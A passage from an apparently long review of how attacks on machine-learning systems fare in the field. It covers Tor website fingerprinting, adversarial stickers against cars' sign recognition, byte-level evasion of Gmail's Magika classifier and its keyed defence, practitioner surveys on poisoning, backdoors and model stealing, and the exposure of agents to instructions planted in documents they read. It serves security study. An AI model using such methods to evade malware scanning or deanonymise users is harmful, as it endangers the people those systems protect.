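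Shadbeh and colleagues argue that the 2022 test put the eavesdropper at an unnecessary disadvantage. An exit relay reveals only the domain, such as example.com, so all the pages of a site had to share one label even though their traffic differs. Some sites had as few as ten training examples, and traffic looks different at an exit than at a guard. An eavesdropper can avoid these problems by visiting the pages and recording the traffic at the guard. In a later study, Jansen and others simulated a correction for the difference between exit and guard, but their median F1 score was only 0.35. Shadbeh and colleagues therefore suspect that the labels and the shortage of examples explain the poor results. They can't check, because Cherubin and colleagues couldn't share their data without risking users' privacy.

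For their own test, they ran a guard relay for more than a year before collecting any data. They then recorded the direction and timing of real users' traffic as background, without storing addresses or trying to find out which sites anyone visited. Their automated browsers in Canada, Australia and Britain visited the monitored pages, which numbered 103 in the main experiment. The classifier had to name the right page or reject the visit as unmonitored.

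The table compares five published classifiers on an older laboratory dataset and on the new data. Each cell gives precision, then recall, measured with ten unmonitored visits for every monitored one.

| Classifier | Laboratory data | Real background, trained on visits from Australia and tested on visits from Canada | Real background, trained and tested on visits from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.951 / 0.940 | 0.956 / 0.922 | 0.979 / 0.966 |
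| Tik-Tok | 0.947 / 0.896 | 0.901 / 0.844 | 0.980 / 0.948 |
| k-fingerprinting | 0.861 / 0.791 | 0.717 / 0.307 | 0.970 / 0.915 |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.969 / 0.958 | 0.089 / 0.031 | 0.980 / 0.968 |
| Holmes | 0.970 / 0.931 | 0.176 / 0.004 | 0.950 / 0.956 |

Real background traffic hardly weakened the best attack. But Robust Fingerprinting and Holmes, which had the best combined scores in the laboratory, failed almost completely when the training and test visits came from different continents. Both depend heavily on timing, and a round trip to the guard took about 150 milliseconds longer from Australia than from Canada. Deep Fingerprinting uses only the order of incoming and outgoing data, which distance changes much less. An eavesdropper who relied on a laboratory comparison on one network would have chosen the wrong classifier.

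### One visit in eleven

The precision figures in the table assume that one visit in eleven goes to a monitored page. Shadbeh and colleagues calculate precision for any ratio r of unmonitored to monitored visits:

precision = TPR / (TPR + WPR + r × FPR)

TPR is the recall, WPR is the share of monitored visits for which the classifier names the wrong monitored page, and FPR is the share of unmonitored visits that raise an alarm. At a recall of 0.90, Deep Fingerprinting had an FPR of about 0.002 after training on 20,000 unmonitored visits, and a precision of 0.80 when r was 100. These figures imply a WPR of about 0.02. With 1,000 unmonitored visits for every monitored one, precision would be:

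0.90 / (0.90 + 0.02 + 1,000 × 0.002) ≈ 0.31

About two alarms in three would then be wrong. Shadbeh and colleagues also found that precision deteriorates rapidly at this ratio.

Their choice of pages suggests that such ratios are realistic for someone who watches everybody. They monitored pages from sites ranked below the top 10,000 in popularity, and estimated that at most one in 10,000 random visits would reach any of 100 such pages. That limit applies to each site separately, and the strict limit for 100 sites together is one in 100. But popularity falls steeply down the rankings, so the true share is probably much lower than one in 100.

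An eavesdropper can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed visits. Tao Wang (2018), in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, argued that earlier attacks failed in large open worlds because their designers had tried to maximise recall, the share of visits to monitored sites that an attack detects. The eavesdropper can also restrict the attack to a smaller set of sites. *How Unique is Your .onion?* (2017) accepts that website fingerprinting doesn't scale to the whole Web, but points out that an eavesdropper can reliably recognise connections to onion services, which are sites hosted inside Tor. There are far fewer of these, and some are whistleblowing platforms or activists' blogs. The danger may therefore be much greater for somebody already under suspicion, or for visitors to a few sensitive sites, than for a typical Tor user.

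### What the Tor test still assumed

The monitored visits in the 2026 test were still artificial, like those in the test set of Cherubin and colleagues. An automated browser loaded one page and waited for it to finish, whereas a real user may close the page early or open others. A guard can handle several tabs fairly well, because Tor normally uses a separate route for each site and the guard can tell the routes apart. An internet provider can't tell them apart. Shadbeh and colleagues simulated an internet provider's view by merging the routes, and Deep Fingerprinting still reached a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91 between Australia and Canada. However, they extracted the monitored visits using start and end times recorded on the user's computer, which an internet provider wouldn't have. This was one of the advantages that Juarez and colleagues had criticised in 2014.

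The background was also an incomplete sample of Tor traffic. Shadbeh and colleagues removed spam, unused connections and very small downloads, and kept about 1% of the routes they had recorded. This filtering was reasonable, because a classifier can easily reject a nearly empty connection and would have received undeserved credit for it. The remaining visits were probably harder to distinguish from monitored ones, but the experiment's base rate can't be used to estimate the base rate on Tor. The number of monitored pages also stayed at around 100, so the test doesn't show how quickly recall would fall if the list were longer.

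Websites also change over time. When Shadbeh and colleagues trained Deep Fingerprinting once and did not retrain it, its recall fell from 0.95 to 0.81 after two months and 0.58 after six. An eavesdropper can retrain it, but has to keep revisiting every page on the list to do so.

During the research, Tor introduced Conflux, which splits a page's traffic between two routes with different guards to reduce congestion. In about 65% of monitored visits, the researchers' guard carried less than half of the page. Deep Fingerprinting's precision fell to 0.56 and its recall to 0.29, again with training in Australia and testing in Canada. But Conflux sends more traffic over the faster route, so a guard with a quick connection to the user carries more of the page. When Shadbeh and colleagues added 128 milliseconds to the round trip to all other guards, the recall of Robust Fingerprinting rose from 0.52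 to 0.88, at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Conflux doesn't hinder an internet provider, which can observe the traffic on both routes.

### Stickers on traffic signs

Many papers describe stickers and posters that fool the sign detectors used in research on self-driving cars. Hiding attacks make the detector miss a real sign, and appearing attacks make it detect a sign that isn't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. But few researchers had tested production cars, and those who did usually tested only one car model.

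In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024; published in 2025 at NDSS, a leading security conference), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars of model years 2023 and 2024, from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The cars' software was secret, so the researchers used transfer attacks. They chose the three published hiding attacks that had worked in the physical world on models other than those they were prepared on, and prepared each one on two freely available detectors. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, which made five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors for each pair, there were 30 combinations.

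| Attack | Transfer success reported in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The average success rate was 6.7% on the cars, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best laboratory result failed every time, although its developers had reported success against one unnamed commercial car. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and they worked in all three attempts. The laboratory success rate of 18.9% for RP₂ greatly understated the risk to that car.

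The three research teams hadn't released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original developers. On the original models, two of the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the published versions and the third did better, so faulty rebuilding is unlikely to explain the failures.

### Why memory makes a sign harder to hide

Most laboratory tests count the camera frames in which the detector misses the sign. Drivers care whether the car displays the sign when they need it, and the two measures can give very different results. Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place, which the researchers call spatial memorization.

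To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed throughout the approach, because one clear look is enough for the car to remember the sign. To make a false sign appear, the attack has to succeed only once. Suppose the approach consists of m periods, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and that an attack succeeds in each period with probability x. If the periods are independent:

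probability of hiding a sign = x^m

probability of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the first probability is about 3% and the second about 97%. A laboratory test that averaged over frames would measure a 50% success rate for both attacks.

Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of these formulas to recalculate results for academic detectors. The success rate of RP₂ fell from 57% to 7%, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The version of SIB that makes false signs appear had a recalculated success rate of 88% with full knowledge and 64% in transfer attacks. The researchers didn't try this kind of attack on the four cars, so the result still needs a field test.

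Memory does not fully explain the cars' results. The car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, and the car that the two attacks fooled had it. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor. Attacks may also have failed because the cars' secret detectors differed too much from those the researchers had used to prepare the attacks. Alecci and colleagues found that such differences are a common reason for transfer to fail.

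The formulas also assume that an attack's success in each period is independent of its success in the others. But a sticker that fools a detector at 20 metres may well fool it at 19, which would make hiding a sign easier than the formulas imply.

The cars' speed may have made hiding attacks look weaker as well. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, starting about 50 metres from the sign. At that speed the approach takes about 22 seconds, whereas at 30 mph it takes less than four. Suppose an attack succeeds in 90% of one-second periods and the car could recognise the sign from the start:

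at 5 mph: 0.9²² ≈ 10%

at 30 mph: 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

The study's reasoning implies that an attack that failed on the roof might often work on the road, although faster driving also changes other factors, such as image blur.

The attacks were also static in the sense used for tests of defences, because their developers had designed them before anyone had described this kind of memory. A designer who knew about it could concentrate on closing the gaps between the distances at which an attack succeeds. The 28 failures are good evidence that the published attacks, unmodified, don't work on most cars, but weaker evidence that the cars would resist an attacker who had bought a car to practise on.

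### A file-type model inside Gmail

Gmail scans attachments for malware, but running every scanner on every file would be too slow. It first looks for signs of known malware, then works out the file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. One tool it uses to identify the type is Magika, a neural network that Google has also released to the public. Magika reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of the file. According to Google, Magika's greater accuracy let the company send 11% more files to specialised scanners.

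In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if an attacker caused only this sorting step to misidentify a file. Even an excellent PDF scanner can't catch a malicious PDF that Magika has sent to a scanner for Windows programs. All of the researchers worked at Google or Google DeepMind at the time, and Gmail's developers gave them permission.

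Anyone could have white-box access to Gmail's model, often the least realistic assumption in an attack paper, because Gmail was using the same parameters that Google had published. The researchers confirmed the match by comparing Gmail's behaviour with that of the public model. They used gradients to choose which bytes to change, with a method adapted from attacks on language models.

Researchers first attacked Magika with 1,130 files of 113 types, ignoring whether the changed files would still open. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them. The researchers then took seven common types, including PDFs, Word documents and JavaScript, and changed only bytes the files didn't need to work. With this restriction, changing 13 bytes was enough for a 90% success rate, and with more changes the attack succeeded on every file. Requiring altered malware to still run was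 only a small obstacle here.

The 90% figure measures how often Magika named the wrong type, not how often malware reached an inbox. Nasr and colleagues tested Gmail's whole pipeline with a single malicious PDF, which Gmail delivered to another account of theirs. They had chosen a file that popular virus scanners didn't recognise. Gmail also uses the file's name, and a file with the usual PDF ending went to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's verdict, so they sent it without the ending. The recipient's computer may not be able to open such a file, though the version of Linux they tested could. The delivery shows that the complete attack was possible, but one file is too few to estimate how often it would have worked.

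### A secret key for the defender

Nasr and colleagues wanted a defence that would make Magika no longer the weakest part of the pipeline, though they did not expect to make it impossible to fool. Retraining the model and keeping the new parameters secret cut the attack's success rate to 35% when the attacker changed 10 bytes and prepared the files on one substitute model. Preparing the files on several substitute models at once recovered most of the lost success. Adversarial training against changes of 10 bytes lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%, which would be a serious drawback for a service that handles billions of emails.

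The researchers chose a defence that scrambles the file's bytes with one round of the standard cipher AES and a secret key before the model reads them. The model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. The cipher spreads a small change over other bytes in a way that depends on the key, so a change that fools a model trained with one key rarely fools a model trained with another. Full encryption would leave the model no patterns to learn, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added more rounds. One round had little effect on accuracy and took less than a microsecond per file.

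To test the defence, the researchers trained 512 substitute models with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Even when they changed 50 bytes, they succeeded only 20% of the time. Google then put the defence into Gmail.

This follows Kerckhoffs's principle more closely than hiding the whole model does, because the design is public and security depends on a key. But the key protects only against attacks prepared on other models. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that somebody with the secret model, or with enough queries to it, could still succeed. An attacker can make a query by emailing a file to their own account, as the researchers did, so the protection also depends on how quickly Gmail would notice thousands of such emails. As with the app store, an experiment on the model alone can't show how difficult the attack would be in practice. The same team designed and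 attacked the defence, and the re-tests of image defences are a good reason for an outside team to attack it too.

The number of bytes is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because someone who can change 13 bytes of a malicious file can usually change hundreds. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found that changing many bytes at random could fool even the defended model. The fall in the success rate is better evidence of protection than the rise from 13 bytes to 50.

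### Do real attackers need gradients?

Nasr and colleagues address the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients. They agree that there are very few known cases of someone using gradients to harm a working system, although researchers have studied such attacks for more than ten years. They give the usual explanation that an easier method is nearly always available, as Gilmer and colleagues had pointed out for image classifiers.

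The researchers present Gmail as an exception, where an attacker would do better with gradients than without. The alternative was to disguise the malware so well that a specialised scanner couldn't recognise it, which takes skill and a lot of work. Fooling Magika required standard methods and a model anyone could download. This case is more convincing than the stop sign, which an attacker could just knock over, because the researchers identified the attacker's goal, the obstacle and an easier way around it.

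The study by Nasr and colleagues shows that gradients could have been worth computing for one product at one time, but not that attackers needed them. People fooled simpler file-type tools long before Magika by exploiting differences between how the tool and the receiving program read a file. Nasr and colleagues don't compare the effort their method takes with that of a search that changes bytes at random, which might be good enough for an attacker who doesn't mind changing many bytes. They also don't report any criminal use of the method.

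### How the surroundings changed the attacks

The laboratory results held up best where the attacker's copy resembled the deployed system in the respects that mattered. Gmail used the same model that the researchers attacked, and Deep Fingerprinting relied on a feature of traffic that is similar in Australia and Canada. But Robust Fingerprinting and Holmes failed almost completely when the network delay changed, and most of the sign attacks failed against the cars' unfamiliar detectors. A researcher can check much of this without a field test by preparing the attack on one network or model and trying it on several very different ones.

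The rest of the system also made a difference, sometimes helping the defender and sometimes the attacker. Gmail's check of file names made attacks harder, as did Tor's split routes, which had been introduced for speed. But Gmail's sorting step let an attacker avoid a sophisticated scanner by fooling only a small model. A car's memory of signs it has already detected makes real signs harder to hide, but may also make false ones more dangerous. Critics are right that an attack on an isolated model is a poor guide to the danger, but they can't assume that the complete system is safer than the model.

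### What field tests can't show

Field tests replace some laboratory assumptions with facts, but usually at the cost of smaller samples and less control. Wang and colleagues made three attempts with each combination. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail three times in a row in about a third of such tests:

0.7³ ≈ 34%

They reply that the car looks at the sign many times during each approach, and that no combination gave mixed results. More attempts would have helped, but three already took over two hours per car, and 30 would have taken at least ten hours, during which the sunlight would have changed. They also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands, and a manufacturer may use different systems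 in different models.

Secrecy makes the results harder to explain and to check. Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which cars they had tested, so they listed five car models, of which they had tested four. Drivers therefore can't find out which car failed to detect the stop sign, and other teams can't easily repeat the test on it. Because the software is closed, the researchers could only guess why that car was more vulnerable than academic machine-learning models. Google's researchers could look inside Gmail and get a defect fixed, which outsiders couldn't have done. But an employer has some influence over what its staff test and publish.

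Ethical and legal limits remove some of the realism that field tests are meant to add. Researchers may not put a misleading sticker on a public stop sign to see whether drivers crash, so Wang and colleagues ran their test on an empty roof. Nasr and colleagues sent malware only to themselves. To label real users' visits, Shadbeh and colleagues would have had to find out what those people were reading, which is the harm that Tor exists to prevent. Field tests therefore tend to leave out the victim, so they don't test whether anyone would open a strange attachment or whether a driver would ignore a sign that the car had missed.

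A result also applies only to the product as it was when tested. Google changed Gmail's model because of the study, so the published attack should no longer work, and nobody outside the company can now confirm that it once did. The four cars may behave differently after a software update. Shadbeh and colleagues had to collect a new dataset after Tor introduced Conflux, and their main figures describe the network before that change.

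## Surveys of people who build and run machine-learning systems

A field test covers a few products, and outsiders seldom learn how companies have set up the rest. Researchers have therefore asked the people who build and run machine-learning systems, to find out how many of these systems give an attacker the access that papers assume. The early studies were mostly about what these people feared.

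### What practitioners feared

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models, though the introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. One analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and worried more about fake emails and ordinary malware.

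Each organisation also chose the attack that would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by collecting its answers. Only two chose adversarial examples, although most academic work at the time was about evasion. (The published votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.)

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* and asked them to draw their systems. Many participants confused attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. One moved from discussing evasion to discussing the keys that protected the company's software. Seven doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the ability, and nine believed they already had something that would work as a defence. But one participant who worked in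 cybersecurity had seen criminals commit "semi-automated fraud" by exploiting gaps in the AI or the processes around it, probably without knowing that anyone studied such attacks.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Twenty-four (17.3%) said someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. The researchers classed only five of these cases as attacks on machine learning, based on the respondents' descriptions. Two of the five involved image-recognition errors in self-driving cars, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused deliberately. The other 19 cases were data breaches or ordinary security incidents, or were described too vaguely to classify.

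Respondents who explained why poisoning or evasion did not matter to them most often said that an attacker couldn't access the data. A later survey by some of the same researchers tested how widely that claim holds.

### What 271 practitioners said about access

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). Each respondent described one project in an anonymous multiple-choice questionnaire. The researchers asked whether third parties could access the training data or the model's parameters, inputs or outputs, and compared the answers with what the six most studied attacks require.

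The table shows the share of respondents who gave third parties the necessary access. It lists the two kinds of evasion separately.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Parameters and inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs, without the parameters | 34.6% |
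| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Property inference | Parameters | 4.8% |

Judged by access alone, every attack was therefore possible against some systems. But Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume more access than attackers have in practice. About a third of respondents (32.8%) let outsiders only submit inputs and see outputs, and 25.1% gave them no access. Five people (1.8%) said that everything was open. These are percentages of all 271 respondents, a quarter of whom skipped at least one of the questions about access.

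### Poisoning and backdoors

A backdoor is a pattern that an attacker plants during training so that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains it. Planting one, like other poisoning, usually means altering training data. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data, and more in the other three. The share was also 10% to 30% in 20 of 32 backdoor papers, and lower in the rest.

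Few respondents let outsiders touch the training data directly, but an attacker may be able to alter it before the company collects it, for instance on a public website. The researchers therefore asked how much of the data came from public sources. About 30% of respondents used no public data, and for another 20% it made up less than a tenth of the training data. The researchers estimated that fewer than 11% of respondents were in the range that most papers study, which they called rare in practice.

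This comparison has two problems. The questionnaire offered no answer between 15% and 25%, so someone whose answer was 20% had to choose another bracket or skip the question. And an attack that requires a tenth of the data is also possible in principle against a company that gets most of its data from the web. A better reason to think the papers are too generous to the attacker is that public data usually comes from many places, so a company may take half its data from the web without any one attacker being able to alter a tenth of it.

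Attackers can also plant a backdoor without tampering with a company's own training data. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained, meaning that they trained it further on their own data. A backdoor in the original model might reach all the companies that build on it. Twelve of the 32 backdoor papers studied this case, which is common in practice.

### Evasion and model stealing

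Only 4.1% of respondents, or 11 people, gave outsiders what a white-box evasion attack needs. The true figure may be higher, because an attacker who recognises the public model that a company fine-tuned can download it and prepare a transfer attack. For black-box evasion and model stealing, Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that published attacks use with the number that respondents allow:

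| Queries | Black-box evasion papers (of 11) | Model-stealing papers (of 40) | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | – | 19.1% |

Most papers fall in the middle rows and few respondents do. The researchers took this as another sign that papers assume impractical access. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, so the shares should be added up:

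at least 1,000 queries: 7.4% + 1.1% + 15.6% = 24.1%

at least 100 queries: 4.8% + 24.1% = 28.9%

Reducing the number of queries an attack needs from 1,000 to 100 would bring only about 5% more of the systems within reach. On these figures, whether a system responds to outsiders' queries at all matters much more than how many it allows. The number of queries would matter more if companies with no limit introduced one, which the researchers say is easy to do.

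The 36.5% in the top row is also uncertain. The lowest answer in the printed questionnaire was "fewer than 10", not "none", so some of these systems probably allow a few queries, which may be enough for an attacker who has prepared a transfer attack. Elsewhere the paper gives a different figure, 48.1%, for respondents who reported that outsiders could not query the model.

Almost all research on model stealing assumes that the attacker can choose the model's inputs, but about 10% of respondents let outsiders see the outputs without choosing the inputs. For another 4.1% of respondents, the model itself was available, so an attacker would not need to steal it.

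### Membership and property inference

Attackers could try membership inference on a larger share of the surveyed systems than any other attack, because they need only to submit a record and see the output. The attack may often fail, however, as it did on the language model Pythia. In a few cases the training data was already public, which left little to infer.

In property inference, the attacker uses a model's parameters to learn something general about its training data, such as the proportion of women among the patients in a medical dataset. Only 4.8% of respondents gave third parties the parameters, and some of those respondents had also published the training data. Of the six attacks, property inference and white-box evasion depend most on access that companies rarely give.

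### Who counts as an outsider?

Grosse and colleagues distinguished third parties, meaning anyone at all, from people within a company, and counted clients in the second group. For many attacks, this misclassifies the attacker as an insider. The criminal with the password-stealing app has a developer account at the app store, and someone who commits insurance fraud is usually a customer. The survey question didn't explain how to classify clients, so respondents may have answered differently about similar systems.

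An attacker may also be able to reach a model that has no public interface. A spammer can send inputs to a spam filter by emailing its users, and an intruder's traffic passes through an intrusion detector even if the operator gives outsiders no access to the model. A respondent could truthfully call such a model inaccessible. For both reasons, the survey probably understates how many systems an attacker could send inputs to. The researchers warn that real vulnerability may be higher, because respondents could report only the routes they knew about.

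Respondents may not have known the answers, either. A data scientist who trains a model doesn't necessarily know what the sales department lets customers do with it. Respondents were allowed to answer the questions about public data and numbers of queries with educated guesses. Only 51.7% of respondents worked on models already in production, so some of the others may have described access that their company only planned to give.

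The researchers found respondents through personal contacts, social media, online groups for machine-learning practitioners and direct messages, and did not pay them. They give a margin of error of about 6%, but that assumes a random sample. More than three quarters of the respondents' companies were headquartered in North America or Europe. Recruiting differently could easily change a result that rests on 11 people, though the result would have to change a great deal for white-box access to appear common.

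The evidence on attackers' assumptions is also limited, because the researchers took it from existing literature reviews, and the review of poisoning covered mainly computer vision. They therefore showed that many well-known attacks assume more access than most respondents give, but not that this holds across the thousands of papers in the field.

### Language models and agents

The survey took place before companies had deployed many AI agents, and the researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. It therefore provides little evidence about systems whose main purpose is to accept text from anyone.

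*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 65.5% of the deployed agents it covers take in what users type in real time, 89.7% read from databases, and 69.0% retrieve confidential or sensitive data. About a third (34.5%) retrieve lasting public data. An attacker who can write something an agent later reads may be able to give it instructions without having an account. The threat model for agents should therefore include everyone who can add to the documents and databases the agents use.

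These figures can't show whether outsiders have more access than in 2023, because the two studies asked different questions about different kinds of system. Also, about half of the agents (52.2%) serve a company's own employees, so many of the "users" are not outsiders. Practitioners ranked security behind the quality of the agents' output, which *Measuring Agents in Production* attributes partly to this internal use. Six of the teams interviewed had still restricted what an attacker could achieve by letting their agents read data but not change anything.

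Other recent studies are about opinions and experience more than access. Some of the 15 industry participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) felt that security was not keeping up with the technology. They also said that even someone who visits a supplier's data centre has to trust that it is secure, a problem that affects any survey about access. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) examines whether professionals' concerns depend on their background. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people about using language models in the security operations centres where they work, which watch for attacks. Those models may have to read text that attackers wrote, such as a suspicious email. Interviews with 15 or 25 people can reveal such situations but not how common they are.

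### Low concern and low risk

In the survey of 139 practitioners, 49.6% thought an attack on their AI systems in the next year was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it was likely or very likely. That lack of concern is reasonable if outsiders really can't reach most of these systems. Grosse and colleagues suggest as much, saying that limited access may help explain why practitioners report so few incidents.

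Low concern can also come from not knowing about the attacks. The 40 respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were significantly more worried about each real attack than the other 99. The researchers also included a made-up attack, in which altered training data deletes a model, to check whether people would rate anything as relevant. Respondents rated it lower than the real ones, but some were still very concerned about it. Knowledgeable respondents were no more worried about the made-up attack than the others, so they were not simply more anxious about everything. People may also learn about attacks because they are already worried, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

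The people who took part may be more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Nine people the researchers contacted declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, hadn't come across the problem or thought it irrelevant to their area. For the interviews at start-ups, Bieringer and colleagues also approached two large multinational companies, and both refused after assessing the risk. Companies with something to hide may be especially likely to decline to take part.

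Counts of past attacks depend on whether anybody noticed them. If a share a of respondents had suffered an attack and a share d of those had noticed it, the share who could report one would be:

a × d

In the survey of 139 practitioners, 3.6% described an attack on machine learning. Assuming all of those reports were correct, the true share would be 7.2% if half of the victims had noticed and 36% if only a tenth had. In the 2023 questionnaire, the researchers asked people to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack, but discarded the question. The answers averaged 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75, as would be expected if people had picked numbers at random.

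Even when someone notices an attack, it may not reach any public record. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) found in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that there were no practical standards for reporting AI security incidents, and proposed a common way to classify such incidents.

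## Records of real attacks on machine-learning systems

Practitioners can report only the attacks they have noticed, so other researchers have looked for traces of what attackers did. One such study, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), grew out of a July 2022 seminar on machine-learning security. The seminar opened with survey results showing that many practitioners saw no reason to protect their models, and several industry participants said that "real attackers guess". The paper presents three case studies and a review of conference papers.

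### Facebook's four layers

The first case study describes how Facebook filtered spam in practice, using four layers of defence. The first layer looked for bots and other automation. The second checked whether an account was fake or stolen, and the third whether it behaved like a normal user. Only the fourth judged the content, for example by looking for nudity or hate speech, and it used the kind of deep-learning model that researchers usually attack. Many papers on evading spam detectors instead assume that a single classifier examines each post and that the spammer sees its verdict at once.

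A black-box attack needs many queries in a short time, which the first layer exists to stop. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait, so the same post can bring different responses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post fools the content model 90% of the time but gets past each of the other three layers only 20% of the time. If the layers worked independently, its chance of getting through would be:

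0.9 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.7%

An experiment on the content model alone would measure a 90% success rate. The case study is good evidence that attacking one model is not the same as attacking the service. It doesn't show how well the service resists attacks, because Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, don't say how much spam each layer stops.

### A hundred phishing pages

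For the second case study, the researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports about AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Apruzzese and colleagues say in the slides of their conference talk that they found no evidence of an incident that involved gradients.

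They then studied a security company that used several image classifiers to detect phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. The detector classified most pages automatically and sent uncertain cases to analysts. In July 2022 there were 9,174 uncertain cases involving the 40 most imitated sites. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. The other pages they reviewed looked unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

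The 100 pages relied on easy visual changes to the elements a detector uses to recognise a brand or a login form. Phishers have used some of these methods for decades. The researchers concluded that attackers do try to evade such detectors, with some success, and have little reason to compute gradients when simple methods work, but said they couldn't be certain because only the attacker knows how a page was made.

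The sample supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title. The detector was uncertain about these pages, but it had not necessarily let them through. An attacker who optimised a page against the detector would try to get it confidently classified as harmless, and the analysts would not have seen a page that succeeded.

The researchers might also have failed to recognise a computed change when they saw one. Suppose that a share s of such pages came from gradient methods, and that the researchers would recognise each of those with probability d. The chance of finding none among 100 pages would be:

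(1 − s × d)¹⁰⁰

If such cases were always recognised, a share of 3% would give a 5% chance of finding none, so the true share would probably be below 3%. If only one in ten were recognised, a share of 30% would give the same chance of finding none. Attackers can also optimise without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the ones that help, as Nasr and colleagues point out in their Gmail study.

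The intentions behind the pages are also uncertain, because a phisher may leave out a logo either to fool a detector or out of carelessness. A page that gets past the detector does harm only if visitors still believe it.

### The price of a query

The third case study is a 2021 contest in which contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code so that each page looked the same in a browser but seven detectors rated it harmless. Each detector returned the probability that a page was phishing, and contestants earned a point for each detector whose probability they pushed below 0.1 on a given page. Ties went to the team that had made fewer queries, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, the organiser's account.

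Four teams reached the maximum of 70 points, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, used about half as many queries as the third-placed contestant, but they finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while that contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. A researcher who measured effort in queries would still rate the winners' attack as the least demanding. The winners had planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries, and changed their minds when they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred. The fourth-placed team apparently automated its search and probably spent little human effort on it.

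Apruzzese and colleagues estimate that the winners took eight times as long as the third-placed contestant. But two people over 42 days is 84 person-days, which is seven times the third-placed contestant's 12. Both figures probably exaggerate the difference in work, because they count calendar days and the winners deliberately waited to see how others did. Based on its own tests, CUJO AI expected a perfect score to take a few days of intense effort.

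Whether an attacker should economise on queries or on labour depends on the system, because query costs vary. The winners used 9,662 fewer queries than the fourth-placed team. At a hypothetical one cent per query, that would have saved them about 97 dollars, less than the cost of two hours of work at 50 dollars an hour. In the app-store example, where each rejected query costs a new 25-dollar account, the same reduction could save more than 240,000 dollars.

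Contestants also had better information than most phishers. They saw each detector's exact score, whereas someone attacking the commercial detector in the second case study would have had to subscribe to the product and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist. The contest shows that experts with such scores could fool these detectors without gradients, but not that criminals could do so as easily.

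### What 88 papers tested

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed research at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of 1,549 papers, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them.

| Feature | Share of the 88 papers |
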